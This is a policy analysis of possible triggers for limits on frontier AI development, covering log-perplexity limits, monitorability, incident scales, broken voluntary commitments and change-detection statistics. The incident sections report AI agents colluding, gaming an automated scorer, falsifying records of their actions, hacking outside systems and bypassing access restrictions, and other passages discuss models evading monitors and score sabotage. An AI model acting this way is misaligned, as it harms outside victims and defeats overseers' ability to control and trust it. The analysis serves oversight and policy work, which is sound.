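With *k* = 10, automating half the work makes research 1.8 times as fast, automating 80 percent makes it 3.6 times as fast, and automating 95 percent makes it 6.9 times as fast. Because the step from 80 to 95 percent nearly doubles the speed, a trigger based on AI's share of the work would have to be set well below 80 percent. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as research work, and lines of code are much easier to count than decisions about which experiment to run.

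METR (2026) has proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that avoids some of these problems. It is the sum of money that buys as much progress when spent on an AI agent as when spent on human researchers. If an agent does better than people on any budget up to $5,000 and worse above that, its expenditure horizon is $5,000. A horizon of $5 million would mean that AI could take over whole projects. Money is easier to compare across companies than a share of the work, but the method requires a good estimate of what people would have achieved with the same budget, which is expensive to obtain.

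Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not reliable enough to serve as a trigger on their own. In a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, and by November 2026 Davidson had concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised. But programmers who overestimated the effect once could misjudge it again, in either direction.

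The last point in the loop is the speed of AI progress, which Anthropic uses for one part of its threshold. This measure is the most closely tied to runaway acceleration, but it is also the last to change, because it can rise only after the automated research has produced results.

### Whether people can still monitor the models

A reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, give people a way to check what the model is doing. METR studied this in 2025 with questions that models could answer only by using a clue. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model had used it. METR also found evidence that monitors detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning, which is encouraging because the most harmful plans are likely to be complex.

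If this stopped being true, it would be a natural warning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects it to become less true. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he predicts that today's main forms of alignment auditing will degrade further and that models will become more aware of when they are being tested. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that companies track how well their models can evade monitors.

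A simple version of the indicator would be a detection rate. Testers would get a model to misbehave in known ways and count how often the monitor notices. The tests would need to include many cases, because a monitor with a true detection rate of 95 percent will usually catch between 91 and 99 cases out of 100. Even a high rate would show only that the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of. A company could also unintentionally make the indicator unreliable by rewarding innocent-looking chains of thought during training.

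These weaknesses matter less if the detection rate helps decide when a halt can end. The company then has to prove that its monitoring works, so it has every reason to provide the evidence. If the rate were used to start a halt, someone would have to prove that monitoring had failed, and the company would have every reason to dispute it. Pachocki's own proposal uses monitoring to help decide when a halt can end, and a different measurement to set the limit.

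### The log-perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" across the AI industry. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token in the test text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then

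log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, "chocolate" adds 0.69 to the total loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the model assigns it 0.1. The average over all tokens is also called the pretraining loss, because pretraining tries to reduce it.

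OpenAI scored its models on a fixed set of its own code. Running the formula backwards turns each score into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token:

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
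| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Seemingly small steps in the score came with large changes in what the models could do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, lists fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems.

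Pachocki expects this quantity to track very different abilities because he thinks most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of data. On this view, new and surprising capabilities appear mainly when models get better at prediction. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research, which is an advantage over measures of automation.

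The score is also available early. A company knows it as soon as pretraining ends, before the later training that turns the model into a useful product, and can often forecast it from smaller runs before the main one starts. The score's link to harm is much weaker. Pachocki writes that he does not know what capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them. A limit in that range would be a general precaution against unforeseen capabilities, which a reluctant government would be less likely to accept than a limit on help with biological weapons.

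### Did progress really speed up in 2026?

The published scores fell slowly for years and then quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. A model developer would take under five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

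So much depends on whether the new rate will last, and METR was cautious. It left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit and described further data that would help interpret the change. The break also does not appear in two broader capability indices. On 5 December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their note had gone through less review than METR's usual reports.

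LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research almost at once. It also had spare compute to use up. gw doesn't claim this explanation is definitely right, but considers it the default until someone offers a better one. It fits the timing well and predicts that the fast decline will end once OpenAI has caught up, so the next few models should help to test it.

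The data may contain errors. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that it is in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, but adds that the scores may not correct for the different ways GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text into tokens.

These doubts are a reason to base a trigger on the level of log-perplexity rather than how fast it falls. A model at 0.70 is equally capable whether it took five months or three years to build. The rate still determines how much warning the parties get. If log-perplexity fell by 0.156 a year, a tripwire at 0.73 would give them about ten weeks before models reached 0.70, but a single large training run could skip past the tripwire.

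### Comparing one company with another

Companies' scores are not comparable as they stand. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the average per token.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −1,000. If one company's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model scores 0.80. If the other's divides it into 1,500, its model scores 0.67 and appears to be past the range that worries Pachocki. OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score.

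The choice of test text is a bigger problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

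A shared test set would make it easier to compare models by loss, but models do better on text that resembles their training data, and companies train on different data. For this reason, Patel and Han chose not to compare their models by loss. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could also raise its model's measured loss by keeping text like the test set out of its training data.

### Making the score worse on purpose

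There are quicker ways to get a bad score. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its log-perplexity infinite. Less drastically, a developer could train a model to put 10 percent of its probability on a nonsense token that never occurs. All its other probabilities would fall by a tenth, which adds −ln 0.9, about 0.105, to the score. This would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.805 and leave the model's abilities almost intact.

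A competent auditor would find either trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They are more worried about changes that might be innocent, such as a new tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Kaplan similarly objects that a company could change its training to make the score look worse while barely harming the model. Davidmanheim thinks log-perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, leaving aside deliberate sabotage of the score. That seems right, and a bad capability score is probably easier to fake than a bad log-perplexity. But under a limit with real consequences, the other parties would suspect sabotage.

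The score can also be misleading when no one has cheated. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the better perplexity is not always the more accurate one. If a new model is more confident than an old one but its accuracy has not risen enough to match, its perplexity will be worse even if it is right more often.

### Progress after pretraining

The most serious objection is that much of the progress since 2023 came after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning, and log-perplexity does not register it. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published scores with Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

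| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The gap between loss and capability is wider over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but Don't Worry About the Vase notes that their log-perplexities differed little. Anyone relying on this indicator alone would have thought OpenAI made little progress between 2023 and late 2025.

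A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore shift work from a fairly predictable kind of training to a riskier one.

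Larsen and colleagues accept most of this. They think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They support the limit anyway, because slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none, and extending a working standard would be easier than creating a new one. Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure, and his phrase "and other measurements" allows for additional measures that could address them. Kaplan would add three: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

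This largely answers the objection, but the added measurements have the same problems as others of their type. If a limit applied when any one of four indicators crossed its threshold, a company would have to game all four to escape it, but any of the four could also trigger a false alarm. If all four had to cross their thresholds, false alarms would be rare, but a company could block the limit by disputing the weakest measurement.

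### Unused research and a missing number

Even a perfect measurement of a company's models would not show what the company knows how to build. During a halt, researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them on a large model. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then catch up very quickly if the limit were relaxed or the company broke it, and that a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, and note that almost every way of slowing AI down creates some potential for rapid catch-up. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap companies' compute, partly because he sees no good way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

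The proposal is still only part of a trigger. Pachocki supplied the main indicator and outlined a consequence but, as Stanciuc observed, named no first limit and no date for it to take effect. He also did not say who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 suggests that the first limit should be above 0.70, but until companies agree on a number, they can endorse the idea without changing their training plans.

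## Can accidents or broken promises serve as triggers?

Anyone can see that an accident has happened, while few people outside the field can say whether a log-perplexity of 0.70 is alarming. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after fallout had set off radiation alarms at a power plant in Sweden. Five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

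### What Chernobyl changed

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in an amount that could affect another country's safety. The country responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and pass on what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather.

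These duties are modest. The treaty sets no threshold for the amount of material, so the country responsible first judges whether it must report an accident. It faces no penalty for failing to do so. Reporting any other accident is optional. A country can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins, and can leave on a year's notice. The assistance treaty is no more demanding, since a country that receives a request for help must answer promptly but may refuse.

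The modesty of these commitments helps explain why governments agreed to them so quickly. Promising to report accidents and keep a contact point open day and night demanded little of them, though it mattered a lot to anyone living downwind. Negotiators could also build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states and took effect on 27 October 1986. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

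Neither treaty restricted how anyone built or ran a reactor. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. A large AI accident could therefore plausibly produce a reporting treaty within months, especially if a draft already existed, but Chernobyl gives much less reason to expect limits on AI development that quickly.

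### Three AI incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it.

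Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, almost eight weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of either. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments better and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. These changes were voluntary, and so was the US government's response, the accord's clause on hacking.

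The Australian case led to the strongest official response. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*). The company said the agent had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records.

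On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine frontier companies. The companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and quickly tell the government about incidents, including "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One is to make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

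The announcement came less than five months after the breach, about as fast as the Chernobyl treaties followed that accident, but it is still only a plan. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) notes that Australia was already tightening its AI rules, so the breach probably affected the content of the rules more than the decision to have them.

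Anthropic's incidents were smaller. On 9 October the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

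Anthropic contacted the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), but this falls well short of a limit on development.

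### The argument over warning shots

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", meaning an event that does little damage but shows that something much worse is possible. Amodei treated the attack the same way in his case for pacing, arguing that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

Such events persuade people partly because they show that something predicted has actually happened. After July 2026, people who worried about AI agents secretly working together no longer had to argue that it could happen, and sceptics had to argue that it would not happen again or would not matter if it did. An incident also creates a victim, who has a reason to demand a response and often has its own evidence.

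Sceptics can still argue that the incident calls only for better testing, which doesn't require a treaty. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards on a test in which some tasks may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. On this view, the company should isolate its tests properly and let agents give up on tasks.

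This better explains why the agents started looking for a way to cheat than what they did next. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical. Better isolation would have stopped this attack without removing the tendency behind it. The case for binding rules here depends on whether every company will isolate its agents voluntarily.

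Getting a warning shot also takes some luck, because the system has to be capable enough to do something alarming but not capable enough to hide it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were already trying to falsify the records of their actions, and sometimes succeeded on a small scale. If later systems get better at this, a year without reported incidents could mean either that the systems are safe or that incidents went unnoticed.

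### Why incidents make poor triggers

If a treaty said only that its limits would apply "after a serious incident", its parties would spend months after an incident arguing over whether it was serious. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Both descriptions are reasonable, and a government that wanted to avoid the limits would use the first.

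Early estimates are also unreliable. The first accounts of the Hugging Face attack described one or two agents, but about 700 were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The true scale became public on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that even then OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed.

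Small incidents can make people less worried rather than more. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

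AI incidents that end without disaster may be making later ones seem less alarming. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic described its October cases as significantly less severe than those it disclosed in July and September. That is probably true, but a few years ago people would have considered it severe for an AI system to break into a server on its own.

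The greatest weakness is that reporting depends on the company at fault. A nuclear accident leaves radiation that other countries can measure, which is how Sweden found out about Chernobyl. Even then, the country responsible doesn't always admit it. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that seemed to come from the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source.

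An AI incident may leave no evidence outside the developer's logs, and even when it affects outsiders, they may not know whose system was responsible. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the swarm for weeks. If disclosing the incident had meant halting its training runs, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

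### What an incident scale could fix

The nuclear industry has rated events on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, since 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale covers failures of safety systems as well as actual harm. A 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant released no radioactive material outside the site, but it is rated level 3 because it disabled safety equipment.

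An AI scale needs this feature even more, because the most informative incidents of 2026 did little damage. An invented version might look like this, with an incident receiving the highest level for which it meets either description:

| Level | Harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None outside the company | A model breaks its rules inside a test environment |
| 2 | Minor and easily repaired | A model acts on an outside system without permission |
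| 3 | More than $10 million in damage | Agents take over outside systems, or work together against their instructions |
| 4 | Deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage | The developer can't stop the system for more than a day |
| 5 | More than 1,000 deaths | Nobody can reliably stop the system |

The false police tip and the Medicare breach would be at level 2 and the Hugging Face attack at level 3. The parties could then agree on triggers in advance. After two level 3 incidents within twelve months, every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators and get the evaluators' approval before testing agents with reduced safeguards. After a single level 4 incident, they would all halt new training runs until investigators had reported.

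This partly solves the problem with severity. Governments could still disagree about the facts, but they would have less room to disagree about how to interpret them. Ratings would need to be provisional, though. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. For AI, it would be safer to start with a high rating and lower it as the evidence improved, because lifting a temporary restriction is easier than making up for a late one.

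A count also works against normalisation, because each incident adds to the total even if people have become used to such incidents. But the count shouldn't include everything. The number of level 1 incidents depends mostly on how many agents a company runs and how carefully it looks for problems, so a low threshold for that level would punish companies that look carefully.

Companies need a reason to report incidents, and one option is to raise an incident by one level if the company took more than 72 hours to report it after finding out. Under this rule, the Medicare breach would count as a level 3 if investigators established that OpenAI knew about it well before September. A company could avoid the penalty by not looking for incidents, so the deadline would have to come with a duty to keep logs and monitor them. The Decoder reports that METR has similarly proposed that companies log incidents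 systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

The wiki incident would probably also be a level 3, since a swarm of agents took over someone else's site. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, but the count would have reached two only in September, when Reuters reported the wiki incident. With prompt disclosure, it might have reached two several weeks sooner.

No scale can guarantee that a moderate incident comes before a catastrophic one. Suppose that one in ten incidents at level 3 or above reaches level 4, and one in ten of those reaches level 5. The chance that at least one of the first two incidents is a level 5 is then 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent. If the proportion at each step is one in three, the chance is 1 − (8/9)², or about 21 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions, which will probably rise as systems become more capable, so states could not estimate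 the risk of a treaty that relied on this trigger alone.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

A broken promise can justify binding rules even without an accident. Evidence that companies don't keep voluntary commitments defeats the usual argument for them, which is that they achieve much the same as a law with less cost and delay. Governments have passed laws in other fields after industries missed agreed targets.

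The most thorough evidence on AI concerns the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

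The average score was 53.3 percent and the median was 50 percent. Companies ranged from 13.3 percent for Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, to 83.3 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

Companies did worse on some of the most important promises. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, and none received full marks. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

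A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so a score of 53 percent does not mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights very well but say little about it for security reasons. Some of the companies with zeros hardly develop models at all.

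The study also made errors in the companies' favour. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, and Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection organisations, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. The study is good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping their word, but weaker evidence of how often they broke it.

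### How much non-compliance would justify a law?

An average score is the wrong threshold because 16 companies could average 95 percent while one left its model weights almost unprotected, and a thief would need to breach only that company. An average would also let a company offset poor security with good educational projects. None of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, but hardly anyone would want a law for that reason.

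It would be better to pick a few promises whose failure could cause serious harm, such as protecting model weights, allowing outside tests and reporting incidents, and check every frontier developer against each. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done six months after making a commitment. An auditor could check these reports and give a company another six months to correct any failure. If even one frontier developer still fell short, the government would make that promise a legal duty for all of them. One uncorrected failure is a low threshold, but the consequence is mild because the law would require companies to do only what they had already promised.

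The consequence should also depend on the kind of failure. Compulsory disclosure and audits are justified when companies can't show that they are keeping a promise, as was the case with the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. A confirmed breach justifies making the promise itself binding. Neither failure is a good reason for a halt that nobody promised, because a broken promise is evidence about the company but weak evidence of how dangerous its next model will be.

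A trigger based on broken promises must also cover withdrawn ones. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause from its policy, so it did not break the promise. Otherwise, the trigger would encourage companies to drop a commitment whenever it was about to become hard to keep.

Using broken promises as triggers would lead companies to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Governments could reduce this effect by applying the resulting law to every frontier developer, including those that had never signed anything, so that refusing to sign brought no advantage. They could also insist on promises that outsiders can check. The new deadlines under the White House accord make checking easier, because on 1 January 2027 anyone can ask whether each of the six companies has hired its auditor.

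Broken promises could trigger an international limit only if companies in all the countries concerned had made them. The Seoul commitments come closest, since China's Zhipu AI signed them alongside American companies. Someone would first have to check every signatory by the same method, with access to more than the documents the companies choose to publish.

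## How late is a threshold crossing usually noticed?

Slow or dishonest reporting is one reason people learn too late that AI has crossed a threshold. Another is that measurements vary by chance, so observers would need time to interpret the scores even if every company published all of them immediately. One surprising score could mean that progress has sped up, or only that the test went unusually well. Waiting for more scores makes the conclusion more reliable but delays detection, and governments still have to act afterwards.

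### Adding up the evidence

Factory inspectors had this problem long before AI developers did. In the 1920s the engineer Walter Shewhart gave them a chart with an upper and a lower limit, and they raised an alarm when a measurement fell outside the limits. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that this method can take a very long time to reveal a small change because it considers only the latest measurement. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that adds up the evidence from successive measurements, known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum).

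To use it, an inspector needs a description of how the measurements behave before the change and another of how they behave after it. Each new measurement then gets a score:

score = ln (probability of this measurement after the change / probability of it before the change)

A positive score is evidence that the change has happened, and a negative score is evidence that it hasn't. The inspector keeps a running total, *W*:

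new *W* = old *W* + score, or 0 if that would be negative

The inspector raises the alarm when *W* reaches a chosen limit. The inspector never lets *W* fall below zero, because years of normal measurements would otherwise produce a large negative total that evidence of a real change would have to cancel first.

A high limit makes false alarms rare but real alarms slow. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out the best possible trade-off. He fixed the average time between false alarms, then looked for the rule with the shortest expected delay in the worst case, whenever the change came and whatever the earlier data looked like. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

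delay ≈ ln *T* / *D*

Here *T* is the average number of measurements between false alarms, and *D* is the average score of a measurement taken after the change, which is the information that measurement provides. Page's test achieves this delay. George Moustakides later proved that no test does better on Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are common.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 / *D* measurements, however rare they already are. The delay can still be long, because *D* can be tiny. If the noise follows a bell curve, *D* is the square of the shift in the average divided by twice the square of the noise's standard deviation. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example in which the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, so *D* is 0.005. Nobody could see the change on a graph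 of the data, and a test closely related to Page's took about 500 measurements to detect it.

### A worked example with log-perplexity

For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that OpenAI's log-perplexity scores fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The quarterly decline therefore grew by 0.0335, from 0.0055 to 0.039.

Suppose an observer gets one new score each quarter, which is slightly generous, since OpenAI's data cover 13 models in about four years. Suppose also that the quarterly changes vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. This figure is an assumption, chosen because it is close to the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Then

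*D* = 0.0335² / (2 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.62

Any quarterly fall larger than about 0.022, halfway between the old rate and the new one, counts as evidence of an acceleration. With invented data, the test might go like this:

| Quarter | Fall in log-perplexity | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.015 | −0.27 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 1.78 | 2.54 |
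| 5 | 0.040 | 0.66 | 3.20 |

An observer who accepts one false alarm every five years (20 quarters) can set the limit at ln 20, about 3.0, and would raise the alarm in the fifth quarter. An observer who accepts one only every 25 years (100 quarters) would set the limit at ln 100, about 4.6, and would still be waiting in the fifth quarter.

Lorden's formula gives the average wait. It is only approximate here, because these false alarms are not very rare. Setting the limit at ln *T* is also stricter than necessary, so an observer could lower it until false alarms came exactly as often as intended. A standard approximation for small samples then gives shorter delays:

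| One false alarm every | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay with the limit lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 22 months | about 16 months |
| 5 years | 14 months | about 9 months |

A sevenfold acceleration could therefore take between nine months and almost two years to confirm. Accepting five times as many false alarms reduces the delay by a third to a half. Halving the noise would shorten it more, because it makes *D* four times as large and cuts a 22-month delay to under six months. Governments would therefore probably gain more from a large, shared set of test text than from agreeing to tolerate more false alarms. A better test can't remove all the noise, though, because some of it comes from real differences between models.

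In practice the delay could easily be longer. The example assumes that the observer knows the old rate, the new rate and the size of the noise, and that each quarter's noise is independent of the last. The independence assumption matters least, because Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to many kinds of dependent data in 1998, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). Choosing the wrong indicator is a worse problem. One of the four measures that Epoch AI checked showed no acceleration, so anyone following only that measure would have had nothing to detect.

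### How late people noticed two real accelerations

In March 2025, METR published its first estimate of AI time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, and found that these horizons had doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted that the doubling time might have dropped to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for that. An update in early 2026 confirmed that the trend had been faster since 2024. Careful observers with good data therefore needed a little over a year to suspect the change and about two years to confirm it. In two years, a quantity grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

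The acceleration in log-perplexity dates from February 2026 but became public only on 22 November, when Pachocki published the scores. METR's analysis appeared two days later. Most of the nine-month delay therefore came from outsiders' lack of access to OpenAI's figures rather than from the difficulty of detecting the change statistically. Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish took some thought because the scores show competitors where OpenAI stands. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December, noted that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

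There had been public hints. gw points out that in about March, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. No treaty panel could order a halt because of a remark like that.

A duty to report each score within 30 days would have made the first figures public by spring. Outsiders would then have had only one or two unusual scores, and would have had to wait for more before they could rule out chance. The two delays overlap, so prompt reporting would have saved less than nine months. It would still be one of the easiest improvements to make, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice in time. Anthropic could see all its own data, yet it told investors that it hadn't noticed one acceleration until afterwards.

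### The time needed to respond

Nuclear inspectors choose their detection-time goals by estimating how long a country would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. The designers of an AI tripwire can also work backwards, from the limit:

tripwire = limit + (yearly fall in the score × years needed to respond)

Suppose governments want no model to go below 0.70, the score is falling by 0.156 a year, and they need 12 months to respond. The tripwire then has to be at 0.70 + 0.156, or about 0.86. OpenAI's recent models are already below it. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks models could reach 0.68 to 0.70 as soon as 2027 if advances in pretraining accelerate.

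The right place for a tripwire depends on the rate of progress, which can change after an agreement is signed. Negotiators in 2025 would have used the old rate of 0.022 a year and put the tripwire at about 0.72, expecting a year's warning. At the new rate, they would have had about seven weeks.

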